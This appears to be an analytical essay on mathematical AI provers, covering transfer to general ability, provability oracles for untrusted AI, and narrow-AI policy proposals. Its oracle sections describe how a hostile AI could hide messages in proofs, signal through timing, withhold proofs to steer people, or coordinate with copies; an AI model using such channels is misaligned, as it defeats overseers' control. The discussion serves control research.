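Suppose a model tackles a planning task by splitting it into cases 50% of the time, working backwards 30% of the time and trying every option 20% of the time, and that only working backwards succeeds. If mathematical training stops the model from trying every option and leaves the ratio of the other two strategies unchanged, its chance of success rises from 30% to 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. If the training instead stops the model from working backwards, the chance falls to zero, even though the model is still capable of it.

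On this account, mathematical training mostly redistributes abilities the model already had. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy absent from the 16 earlier answers to the same question, which is some evidence that training does more. But 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 72% of such samples.

### Provers that know little else

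All these experiments began with models already trained on a broad range of text. They show how mathematical training affects such models, but can't show whether it would create general ability in a system that had learned little else. A prover trained only on formal proofs couldn't take most of the tests, because it couldn't read the questions. Even AlphaProof first learned from a large amount of code and mathematical text. No public experiment seems to have trained a model on formal proofs alone and then measured how quickly it learns something else.

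Researchers could first check whether a prover's skill extends beyond Lean. *MathAdv* (2026) provides 298 problems in Lean, most of them with companion tasks. These tasks are to give the answer in ordinary language, identify the theorem or idea that matters most, and solve a version of the problem that experts have rewritten to look different. A prover that can write the Lean proof but fails the companion tasks probably has a skill that depends on the formal language.

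Training a model on questions from one subject may not keep its abilities narrow. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models learned from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. They generally got better at mathematics even when every question was about code or science, because the teacher was good at mathematics. If the reverse also holds, a general teacher could pass on other skills through mathematics problems. A developer who wants a narrow prover would then have to control both the teacher and the practice questions.

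### Yudkowsky's argument about deep and shallow provers

In September 2021, the AI risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo discussed whether an AI needs general ability to prove theorems. Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without having any goals about the outside world. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes several of Yudkowsky's replies.

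Yudkowsky replied that people prove theorems with abilities they also use to make stone axes and to deal with each other. He said that Ngo "would see it as more plausible that proving math theorems would generalize" to making axes and manipulating people if Ngo knew what these abilities were. He added that human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He compared the difficulty of building a system that can only prove theorems to that of building one that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones, since almost everything it learns for the first task also serves the second.

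But Yudkowsky also thought a different kind of prover might work: a "shallow mind" that had memorised a huge number of simple proof patterns by playing against itself, with an outer program like AlphaZero's to direct the search. Wide memory and deep search might be enough to prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, "without that system ever abstracting math as deeply as humans do". He said he wasn't sure this would work, but his understanding of intelligence didn't rule it out. He worried more about a mathematics-trained system that reached Einstein's level than about one with much less general intelligence.

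Ngo argued that an AI would lack skills it never needed in training. For example, a chief executive has to stay coherent over long periods, but an agent trained on experiments that last a few hours might forget what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky replied that a language model trained on about 380 tokens at a time had later handled about 4,000, and that a further tenfold increase wouldn't surprise him.

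AlphaProof has roughly the design Yudkowsky described, and its olympiad results show that deep search can achieve a lot. But the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs came from general models. Broad ability is therefore enough for such proofs, but it is unclear whether it is necessary, because nobody seems to have given a pure prover comparable computing power.

The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is some evidence for Ngo's view. Claude's agents were already strong mathematicians, but the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project. Long-term coherence was a separate problem from mathematical ability, and the team solved it at least partly by organising the work better.

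### What the Riemann proof says about other abilities

Yudkowsky now reads the Riemann proof as a warning about AI in general. In a statement quoted in full in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he compares it to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. He puts weapons-grade at 90%, but says the same process may soon reach that level. He expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. He argues that earlier results left open whether AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, whereas people had picked out the Riemann hypothesis in advance.

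Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues that AI research takes less intelligence than solving the Riemann Hypothesis, so models can automate it, according to Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*. He says AI still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to outperform the best people in every field. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him as saying that in other areas "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

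Wang treats intellectual difficulty as a single scale, so that a system that can do the hardest thing can also do everything easier. But chess computers beat the world champion decades before any computer could hold a sensible conversation, which most people find far easier. Work in many fields also depends mostly on know-how and experiments. Yudkowsky's claim is more careful because it covers only what people can test, but some things, such as new drugs, take years to test.

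Understanding AI illustrates the opposite reading with models that may solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* arranges fields on a scale from deductive to inductive. Theoretical computer science, which is as deductive as mathematics, has also seen a series of major AI results. In physics, which depends on experiments, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic theory of quantum gravity. This failure is weak evidence, because physicists have failed at the same task for decades.

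Claude's own forecasts were also poor. thezvi mentions that Claude gave such an effort a 0.05% chance of proving the hypothesis within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. This suggests its judgement is weaker than its mathematics, though human forecasters were also far off.

International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out that the proof has no immediate practical applications. This doesn't settle the dispute, which is about what else the methods can do. An AI planning a wedding badly wouldn't settle it either, because Yudkowsky's claim doesn't cover work that is hard to test.

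The two readings lead to different predictions about fields outside mathematics and code where a computer can easily score the results, such as the design of antennas or engine parts in a simulator. On Yudkowsky's reading, progress there should be rapid once developers apply the same methods. If they make a serious attempt and progress remains slow, the skill is probably narrower than he thinks.

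A company could test transfer more directly by training one copy of a large general model heavily on mathematics and giving another copy the same amount of training on something else. It would compare the two on tasks unlike either kind of training, and measure how much practice each needs to learn a new skill. Yang, Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type, but only an AI company could do it with a model as strong as the ones behind the 2026 proofs.

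### Methods and money that carry over

A training method developed for mathematics can improve general-purpose AI even if training a model on mathematics does not improve its other skills. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares several attempts at the same problem, in a 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. According to Yang, Wang and colleagues, most of its refinements were also developed for mathematics and code. In their experiments, the method raised accuracy from about 21% to 98% in logic and from 10% to 37% in science.

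In Wang's account of recent progress, mathematics also came first. He says OpenAI's o3 model mastered a difficult school competition in December 2024, and that over the next two years developers added knowledge of other fields and the ability to act as an agent. The models then became strong at coding and cybersecurity. Much of the organisation behind the 2026 proofs, such as running thousands of agents and sharing their best ideas, isn't specific to mathematics.

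A mathematical AI could also earn money for other projects. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* suggests finance, materials science and theoretical chemistry as sources of income. It proposes spending the profits on preventing dangerous AI research, but another owner could spend them on building general AI. One commenter warns that somebody would almost certainly try to steal or copy a system that earned $100 billion.

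### Theorems that improve AI itself

Better mathematics could make AI cheaper to train, because training consists largely of matrix multiplication and similar calculations. The known savings so far are small. AlphaEvolve's faster routine cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and the new theoretical limits for matrix multiplication don't help for matrices of practical size.

A good theory of how neural networks learn might be worth more. Developers now have to run expensive experiments to find out which design or mixture of data works best, and a theory that predicted the results could save much of that cost.

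Theory has contributed little of this kind to deep learning, where practice usually comes first. Adam, one of the most widely used methods for adjusting a network's parameters, was published with a proof that it would converge on a good solution. In 2018 researchers showed that the proof was wrong and gave simple problems on which Adam fails, but engineers kept using it because it worked.

Cheng and colleagues' formula also came after experimenters had seen mathematical training improve performance on some tasks and harm it on others. The team derived curves for how performance grows with the amount of computing used for reinforcement learning, but how well these predicted later results depended on the training data and the subject.

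This record may partly reflect how slowly people work. A theorist can spend months on one simplified model of a network and then find that its assumptions don't hold for real ones. A prover that worked through thousands of sets of assumptions in a week might find some that are both realistic and useful. Checking those assumptions against real networks would still take experiments and computing power.

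Understanding AI says that proving the Riemann Hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes models more capable, so faster AI progress might follow, though nobody knows. The similarity matters most for a general model that can write training code, run it and learn from the result. A system that only proves theorems couldn't do this work, so it would probably speed up AI development much less.

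### Whether a superhuman prover is a superhuman programmer

A prover could most easily affect AI development through programming. Lean treats proofs as programs, but a system that is superhuman at writing proofs would not necessarily be superhuman at programming. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* assumes only that a mathematical AI would also be strong in computer science "as long as tasks are formally defined".

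Even then, a good proof can be a bad program. Every whole number n has a square root rounded down, which is a whole number r that satisfies:

```
r²  ≤  n  <  (r + 1)²
```

A prover can show this by induction. For n = 0, r is 0. If r works for n, then either r or r + 1 works for n + 1. Written in a suitable form, this proof is also a program that finds r by counting up from zero, which takes a million steps when n is a million. A programmer would instead repeatedly halve the range of candidates, which takes about 20 steps. The kernel accepts both, so the prover may produce the slow version unless the specification limits the running time.

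Huan and colleagues' experiment also suggests that mathematical skill doesn't guarantee programming skill. Their two copies were almost equally good at competition mathematics, but one had improved at programming and the other had got worse. These models solved problems in ordinary language rather than in Lean, so the result may not hold for formal provers. Programming skill doesn't guarantee skill at proof either. On Xie and colleagues' contest problems, GPT-5.5 wrote nearly all the ordinary programs correctly but completed few of the proofs.

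A superhuman prover would probably be an excellent programmer on tasks that somebody can specify completely, including how fast the code must run, such as writing a compiler or an encryption routine. Most programmers spend much of their time on other things, such as finding out what users want and fitting new code into old systems.

Finding security flaws depends less on knowing what users want. Once there is a formal model of a program, "some input makes this program write outside its memory" is already a precise statement. A pure prover might therefore become good at attacking and defending software before it is very useful for writing ordinary applications.

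## Limiting a system to checked proofs

Nobody can yet rule out that a very strong prover also has general abilities, including the ability to deceive people. A developer could therefore assume the worst about the AI and limit its output. The strictest version of this idea is a provability oracle, which outputs only whether it found a checked proof of a given statement.

### One bit per question

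*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* (2022) describes how such an oracle could work:

1. People write a statement in a formal language.
2. An untrusted AI, isolated from the outside world, searches for a proof and sends what it finds to a checker.
3. The checker, a simple program, outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise.
4. The checker deletes the proof, so nobody reads it.

An AI that can write to its users might persuade, bribe or threaten them. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, points out that even a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis could contain a hidden message. Showing users only a single bit, which is 1 if a checker accepts a proof and 0 otherwise, protects them from such messages. If the checker is sound, the AI can't produce a 1 without a proof, so it can choose only whether to submit one. It might also try to send a signal through the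 time it takes, so Christiano's checker accepts proofs for a fixed period, say ten minutes, and always reports at the end.

Comparator, the tool that checks whether an AI has proved exactly the original statement, already does much of the checker's job. It builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop malicious code from affecting the rest of the computer. Its documentation lists what users still have to assume, including that the sandbox works and that at least one of the kernels they run is correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attacks. It adds that even the strictest check can't catch a mistake in the trusted statement.

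An oracle needs more than Comparator, which isolates the proof but not the AI that wrote it. Kernel bugs also matter more when the checker deletes every proof, because nobody can recheck old results after developers fix a bug.

### Yudkowsky's dialogue

Yudkowsky explains the drawbacks of such restrictions in a dialogue between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who looks for flaws. Bob's first objection is that the AI is safe only if its developers manage to give it no other goals. An AI that acts in the world might also protect people from dangerous AI systems, which is much harder to do by answering questions.

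Alice puts the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a radio link for its answers. Bob replies that people can't foresee everything a far more intelligent system might try, and that it can still manipulate them through its answers. Alice then lets the AI send only a few bits, at a fixed time, to indicate which of two policies would better protect the world. But a hostile AI could recommend the worse policy.

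Finally, Alice limits the AI to proving theorems that people have chosen in advance, using the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A verifier reads each proof, outputs 0 or 1, and is then burnt. Bob agrees that this might work, but says the system is now useless.

Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and says the oracle could advance mathematics by two centuries. Bob, speaking for Yudkowsky's research institute, answers that its researchers hardly ever know which theorem they need, and that the oracle would have advanced their work by perhaps a week or a month. An oracle that also suggested theorems would be more useful, but it would again have many ways to influence people.

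The events of 2026 support Bob on this point. People now have an answer to Alice's question, along with the whole proof, and so far this has done nothing to protect them from dangerous AI. But Yudkowsky's standard is demanding, because he wants a use that would stop a catastrophe from AI that other people build. Verified software would be worth having even if it couldn't do that.

### Other answers that are easy to check

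The same design works for any question where a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" if someone supplies the right evidence. Computer scientists call this class of questions NP.

For example, the *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*, a contest based on the Equational Theories Project, asks whether one equation about an operation * implies another. If x = x * y holds for all x and y, then x = x * x also holds, because y can be x. To show that the reverse fails, the AI can submit a table for an operation on just 0 and 1. Three tables work:

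```
0*0  0*1  1*0  1*1
 0    0    0    1
 0    1    0    1
 0    1    1    1
```

In each table, 0 * 0 = 0 and 1 * 1 = 1, so x = x * x holds. But each has an entry that breaks x = x * y, such as 1 * 0 = 0 in the first. The checker inspects four entries and outputs 1, without revealing which table the AI submitted.

If people saw the table, the AI could choose which of the three to show them. That is harmless here, but a long answer may have a vast number of valid versions. Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) explains that the AI has such a choice only when a problem has more than one valid answer, and that it can use the choice to influence people.

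People can remove this choice by asking for the table that comes first in numerical order, one digit at a time. They ask whether any valid table starts with 0, then 00, then 000, and the answer is yes each time. No valid table starts with 0000, because 1 * 1 would be 0, so the first table is 0001. Christiano estimates that this method takes two questions per bit, but that a cleverer one could extract a trillion-bit proof with about 80 questions.

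It can be hard to know whether to believe a "no". Anyone can check the "no" in the example above, but for a large problem a complete proof that no answer exists may be impossibly long. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests interactive proofs, in which the checker asks the AI a series of unpredictable questions. A colour-blind person can use this method to test someone's claim that two balls differ in colour. They hide the balls, choose at random whether to swap them, then show them again and ask the other person whether they were swapped. If the balls looked identical to everyone, the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be about one in a million.

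In principle, interactive proofs can settle any question that an ordinary program could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the program took. But the AI still has to find the answer and take part in the exchange, and the post's author doesn't know how much extra work that would be.

### Why "no proof found" says little

When the basic oracle outputs 0, the statement may be false, or it may have a proof that the AI couldn't find. Let q be the probability that a proof exists, as people judged it beforehand, and d the probability that the AI finds a proof if there is one. After an output of 0, the probability that a proof exists is:

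```
q(1 − d) / ( q(1 − d) + 1 − q )
```

If q is 50%, the probability falls only to 48.7% when d is 5%, but to about 9% when d is 90%. A 0 therefore gives much information only about statements that the AI would almost certainly prove if it could.

For open problems, d is probably low. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) ran a prover on 236 research statements listed as open, and it settled eight. Its failure on the other 228 is weak evidence about them. In other tests, some of its proofs took up to 95 hours of work, so an oracle with a shorter time limit would have output 0. Asking for a proof of the negation can help, but some statements can be neither proved nor disproved.

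A hostile AI could also withhold proofs to influence what people do next. If it can prove 20 statements and chooses which proofs to submit, it can produce about a million patterns of answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) makes a similar point about AI systems restricted to a short list of answers. Even if every five-bit message is safe, two of them together form a ten-bit message that may not be.

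Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want the AI to maximise only the reward for its next answer, and they want people to judge each answer before asking another question. A proof checker can check a 1 immediately, but it can't distinguish an honest 0 from a dishonest one. Christiano proposed using a new AI for each question and destroying any that failed to find a proof. Commenters objected that the AIs might coordinate without communicating, by predicting each other's actions. Christiano later wrote that the scheme doesn't work.

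People could also decide in advance which question they will ask after each possible answer, so that a withheld proof can lead them only to a step they have already planned. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* suggests this but acknowledges that it may be a severe handicap, because people would already need a plan that the answers could complete.

### The search for a decisive use

Yudkowsky has said that if proving some theorem could by itself save the world, he would put that research ahead of everything else. In response, *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes using a mathematical AI's profits, perhaps $100 billion or more, to fund an organisation that looks for dangerous AI research, persuades people to stop and supports international bans.

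The post puts the CIA's annual budget at $15 billion, so $100 billion would fund an agency of that size for almost seven years. But the mathematical AI's main role in the plan is to raise the money. A commenter points out that raising the money and running the organisation are two separate plans, and the author agrees that a rich backer could fund the organisation without waiting for the AI. The author also admits to having thought much less about how to stop the research, which is the hardest part.

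*A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* proposes 20 uses, from secure encryption and chip design to a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". It assumes an oracle that turns an informal problem into a formal one, finds the answer and explains it in readable language, which means the oracle outputs much more than one bit. Critics replied that most of the problems have no formal statement and that writing one would be the hard part. The author estimated that only two or three of the uses would be practical with the systems people are likely to build before superintelligence.

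Two of the ideas in *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* come closer to Yudkowsky's standard.

**Designing nanotechnology.** The post argues that machines built from individual molecules would clearly be powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI, but leaves open whether an oracle could design them. People would have to describe mathematically how the machine's parts behave, what it should do and how to build it with existing equipment. They would also have to rule out harmful side effects, which requires a world model and a definition of harm that nobody has. Extracting the first valid design in a fixed order would prevent the AI from choosing a dangerous one, but wouldn't help if most valid designs were dangerous.

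**Replacing neural networks with readable programs.** People could ask the oracle for a program that does a network's job but that they can understand. The statement could take this form:

```
Some program in the class C, at most k bits long,
makes at most e errors on the data D.
```

This suits the oracle well because the checker only has to run the program on the data. People could begin with small networks. But they would have to define C so that its programs are readable, and even a short program can be as hard to understand as a network. The program might also behave badly on inputs outside D, as a network can. This seems the more promising of the two ideas, though people could still build programs that no one can read.

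### Mathematical oracles as components

An oracle could also be useful as part of a larger system. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) distinguish between two kinds of oracle: a superintelligent AI that only answers questions, and a specialised program that a larger AI consults. They regard computer algebra systems, which solve equations and simplify formulas, as primitive examples of the second kind.

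These systems can do calculations that proof assistants find difficult. In one of Sarma and Hay's examples, the proof assistant Isabelle proves by induction that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ when n is at least 5, and the algebra system Maple expands (x + 1)⁵ for it. Neither could do the whole proof alone. But algebra systems make mistakes in special cases. One returns this formula:

```
∫ xⁿ dx  =  xⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)
```

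The formula xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1) for the integral of xⁿ divides by zero when n = −1, where the correct answer is ln x. Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI could exploit such flaws in a computer algebra system to mislead its users. Researchers can avoid these flaws by building the algebra system inside a proof assistant, which proves every simplification. In 2017 this meant redoing hundreds of person-years of work, but AI that writes formal proofs could now do much of it.

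The proposal is practical, but it doesn't make the larger system safe. If a general AI chooses the questions and acts on the answers, a correct oracle removes only one source of error.

### What people gain when more comes out

The more an oracle reveals, the more useful it becomes and the more an untrusted AI can choose:

| What people receive | What they can do with it | What the AI can choose |
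|---|---|---|
| One bit | Rely on a statement they already had | Whether to submit a proof |
| The first valid answer in a fixed order | Use a program or design | Whether to answer each question |
| Any valid answer | Use it after far fewer questions | Which answer to give |
| A readable proof | Learn the method | The argument and its wording |
| Theorems of the AI's own choice | Explore ideas they hadn't thought of | The subject as well |

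An answer that passes the check may still be worthless. According to *Comparator*'s documentation, if people leave a definition for the AI to fill in, the AI may supply one that meets the formal conditions without answering the question. Another reviewer, possibly a person, then has to look at the answer.

A readable proof gives the AI much more freedom. A proof with 1,000 places where either of two wordings would be valid can carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 125 characters of hidden text. Software could remove some of this freedom by standardising variable names and the order of lemmas. The AI would still choose the argument, which is what mathematicians want to learn from.

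In *Truth Without Comprehension*, Yu and Jia (2025) propose that every proof should have at least one version that people can understand with limited resources. This would help with the complaint that AI proofs teach mathematicians nothing, but an oracle that deletes its proofs can't meet the requirement.

An AI that proposes its own theorems can influence people even if every theorem is true, because its choice of theorems determines what they think about. The risk is greatest if it proposes a design for another AI with a proof that the design is safe. In a comment on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Yudkowsky doubts that people will be able to verify an AI designed by a hostile superintelligence before they can build a safe one themselves. The proofs he had in mind were meant to ensure that the good intentions of trusted programmers were preserved as an AI changed itself, and he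 thinks that verifying a finished AI from a hostile source would take much stronger methods.

### How provers ran in 2026

Developers in 2026 gave their provers far more freedom than Alice's oracle has. Moalla and colleagues' system, built at Meta, lets a general model edit a Lean file, search Mathlib and test pieces of a proof. Lean reports errors and open goals after every edit, and a separate program checks the finished proof. If the program rejects it, a language model summarises the attempt and the work continues. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) describes a prover that is built on Claude Code, a general coding agent, and can run code and search for theorems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) mentions that outside programs can use the prover Aristotle through a public interface.

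Moalla and colleagues found that efficient access to Lean largely determined how many problems a model solved and at what cost. A developer could still keep Lean, Mathlib and the search tools on the isolated computer and let out only the final one-bit answer, so a provability oracle wouldn't have to be a weak prover.

It would be harder to give up the proofs themselves. Moalla and colleagues published the proofs of their eight results, and they also learned from proofs that exposed badly written statements. For example, their system disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago, because that version was missing a condition. A one-bit oracle would have reported only that the disproof was valid. People would have suspected a mistake in the statement because the theorem is so famous, but they might have believed a similar result about an open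 conjecture.

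## Proposals to develop narrow systems first

A provability oracle restricts a single AI system, but some researchers and campaigners want to restrict the whole industry. They propose that companies keep building specialised AI but postpone AI that is both general and very capable until people know how to control it. A mathematical prover seems like the kind of AI they would permit, but this depends on whether a given proposal restricts autonomy, general ability or computing power.

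### What the proposals would permit and forbid

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that people could get superintelligent work from a large collection of AI services, without needing a superintelligent agent. Each service would do a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service, for example, may need to know a great deal about the world, but it only translates. Services can also check each other, as when one proposes a plan and a competitor criticises it.

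Drexler wants guidelines that encourage this approach and doesn't call for a ban. A prover is a typical service, even if a general model runs inside it. The collection of services would not be narrow, though. Drexler says it could do theoretical physics, and one of its services would develop new services, so AI could still improve very quickly. He also warns that somebody could use the services to build a dangerous agent.

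The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes legal liability and computing limits in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He considers AI most dangerous when it combines high capability, autonomy and generality. Anyone who builds or runs such a system would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for the harm it causes even if they were not at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system is small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. No model could exceed 10²⁷ operations for all the work behind its output, including training, or 10²⁰ operations per second while running.

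In *Engineering the future*, another chapter, Aguirre counts DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo among the least problematic kinds of AI, because it is capable but narrow and easy to control. A specialised prover would belong in the same category. A general model that works on proofs for days in large groups is capable, general and fairly autonomous, so its developer would have to show that it is controllable.

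Such a model probably wouldn't reach the speed limit. Suppose 10,000 agents, as in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes search, each write 100 tokens a second, and each token takes 2 × 10¹² operations. Together they perform 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is above the 10¹⁸ at which Aguirre would require a report but 2% of the limit.

*A Narrow Path*, written in 2024 by staff at the campaign group ControlAI, argues that most AI development is beneficial but that superintelligence poses a threat of extinction. It aims for a solution that would last at least 20 years. ControlAI would prohibit AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment, and would limit how generally capable any system may become. A prover would stay legal unless someone used it to improve AI, and proving theorems about faster training might count as such a use.

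The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². People could keep using existing AI. Taken alone, these thresholds apply regardless of a model's purpose, so a large prover could be illegal while a small chatbot needed no permission.

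Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. This ban could affect mathematical AI more than the thresholds would. Group Relative Policy Optimization, for example, came out of work on mathematics but also improves models in other fields.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of restriction in 2025. Their "Scientist AI" would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities, but would have no goals of its own. It could know about any subject, so it would be narrow only in what it does. A prover that answers questions fits this description, but most provers learn from rewards for success, and Bengio and colleagues worry that such training can give an AI goals.

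| Proposal | A prover trained mostly on mathematics | A general model used only for proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | A typical service | Also a service, if its task is bounded |
| Keep The Future Human | Ordinary liability | Strict liability unless the developer shows that it is passive or controllable |
| *A Narrow Path* | Legal unless it improves AI | Legal only below a limit on general ability |
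| Scher and colleagues | Free, monitored or banned, depending on training | Existing models allowed, new ones above 10²⁴ operations banned |
| Bengio and colleagues | Acceptable if it has no goals | Acceptable if it has no goals |

### Why tools tend to become agents

The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI which only gives people information will lose out to AI that acts, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up the rest can at most double the overall speed, so a firm that removes the supervisor has a large advantage.

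Human supervision can also make results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. From around 2007, according to Gwern, players increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including slips with the mouse.

Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each and which experiment to run next. An agent can also choose to just answer, so in principle it never has to be worse than a tool.

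*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI developers already build agents because their users want them. Drexler accepts that the need for speed can push people to hand tactical decisions to AI, but he expects them to keep strategic ones, where speed matters less, mistakes are more serious and people have time to evaluate the AI's advice.

Evidence from mathematics supports Gwern's claim about learning. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, solved far more formal tasks when it could run Lean and revise its work. But a prover can take all these actions on an isolated computer that releases only checked proofs. As long as the isolation holds, the system serves its users as a tool even though it acts as an agent inside that computer.

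The economic argument is weaker here than in trading. A kernel can check a proof without a human, so a company doesn't have to give the AI more power to remove people from that step. But people are still slow at choosing questions and understanding the answers, so a company in a hurry might let the prover choose its own theorems, or might apply its results to software that nobody has reviewed.

Competition from general models is a bigger problem for plans to build narrow systems first. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 442*, describes a shift from highly specialised mathematical models to general ones with the right tools. His example is Numina-Lean-Agent, which uses standard general models and solved every problem in the 2025 Putnam competition, matching proprietary systems. If a general model with Lean does as well as a specialised prover, a company has little commercial reason to train the specialised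 one. Buyers might still prefer the specialised prover if it were cheaper to run or they needed a system with no other abilities. Otherwise, companies would probably build narrow systems first only if a law or a funder required it.

### What Harmonic is building

Harmonic, the company behind the prover Aristotle, started with mathematics but planned to expand into other fields. It announced that it was building "mathematical superintelligence". Its founders argued that ordinary language models are often as confident about wrong answers as about right ones, and are therefore unusable in most safety-critical work. They named aerospace, chip design, industrial systems and healthcare as early markets, and expected their research to lead to "more powerful and reliable AI systems across different domains".

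They also promised output "guaranteed to be correct", but in their first results the strength of that guarantee depended on the set-up. They tested Aristotle on 48 problems from miniF2F, after training it on 392 others from the same benchmark. It solved 83% when it could pass simple subproblems to outside computer algebra systems and use the answers without checking them, and 63% when the whole proof had to be in Lean. The additional solutions, about ten, had a weaker guarantee because algebra systems make mistakes in special cases.

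A month later, Harmonic's *One month in* announced a score of 90% and a way to use Aristotle in ordinary language. A user types a problem, and Aristotle translates it into Lean, proves it and answers in both languages. This makes the prover much easier to use, but it risks a specification gap, because an AI writes the formal statement, which may not match the user's problem. The company's long-term goal was "verifying all of the world's reasoning".

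Harmonic's Aristotle has a specialised design, but the company has much broader uses in mind for it. *Mathematical Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Harmonic's founders, Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim, describes a system that combines a tree search with a method for guessing lemmas and separate modules for geometry. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* claims that the same architecture can support scientific research, precise engineering and code that no human has to verify.

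In 2026, Harmonic described its approach as combining automated theorem proving with "recursive self-improvement". The latter term could mean that the prover trains on its own successful proofs, as AlphaProof and most other provers do, or that AI designs better AI, which ControlAI would prohibit. A law that treated "mathematical AI" as harmless would have to distinguish between the two.

### Whether people should work on it

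Companies are building mathematical AI anyway, so researchers who care about safety have to decide whether to help. Hilton weighs four considerations for this decision in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*.

The first is the transfer of mathematical skill to other abilities. Hilton considers this a significant possibility but doesn't think it should dominate the decision. Beyond human level, a prover would rely increasingly on specialised intuitions, and strong mathematicians are not usually experts at everything else. Experiments so far have found modest and uneven transfer from mathematics, which is consistent with this view, but nobody has published one on a model as strong as those behind the 2026 proofs.

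Hilton gives more weight to the way that work on mathematics helps a company build other AI, by leading to general discoveries about machine learning and earning the company prestige. Hilton thinks this, together with the tractability of mathematics, is probably the main reason that AI companies have prioritised it. But other work on AI capabilities has the same effect, so the argument applies to capabilities work in general.

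The main argument for developing narrow mathematical systems first is differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Hilton expects superhuman mathematics to help defenders more than the average scientific advance, because it makes formal verification easier. Superhuman mathematics could also speed up theoretical alignment research, where mathematical AI was already helping. The argument is stronger for ordinary software than for encryption, as the attack on HAWK showed.

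Replaceability reduces the effect of any individual's choice. Let v be the net benefit of the work, which may be negative, and r the share of it that others would do anyway. The individual's effect is then:

```
(1 − r) · v
```

If others would do 95% of the work anyway, r is 0.95 and the effect is a twentieth of v. Replaceability reduces harm as well as benefit, so it doesn't show whether the work is good. Since Hilton wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all put large efforts into mathematics, which makes r higher for someone who joins one of them.

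Hilton considers work on superhuman mathematics "mildly preferable" to other capabilities work, but thinks the effects would be fairly similar. Hilton wouldn't choose it first for most people with the right skills unless they were committed to working on capabilities anyway.

The same considerations seem to favour people who use provers more than those who build them. A commenter on Hilton's essay fears that too few theorists will work on getting AI to solve alignment problems, even if AI could solve them. AI companies have strong reasons to build better provers but weaker reasons to apply them to alignment theory or to verify free software that everyone relies on. For these uses, r is probably much lower, and v is more clearly positive.

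### Four ways to define "narrow"

A law that favours narrow systems needs a definition that inspectors can apply. A powerful general model that its owner uses only for proofs would be difficult to classify.

**Training data.** A law could call a model narrow if its developer trained it only on mathematics and code. AlphaProof might pass, although mathematical texts contain a lot of ordinary language. A general model would fail, however its owner used it. One way to check is attested training, which Aguirre recommends. The hardware produces cryptographic proof of which code, data and computing power went into a model. An inspector could confirm that the developer used only the declared files, but somebody would still have to search hundreds of billions of tokens for forbidden material. If a general model helped write the files, as Gemini did for AlphaProof, the new model may also pick up skills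 from it.

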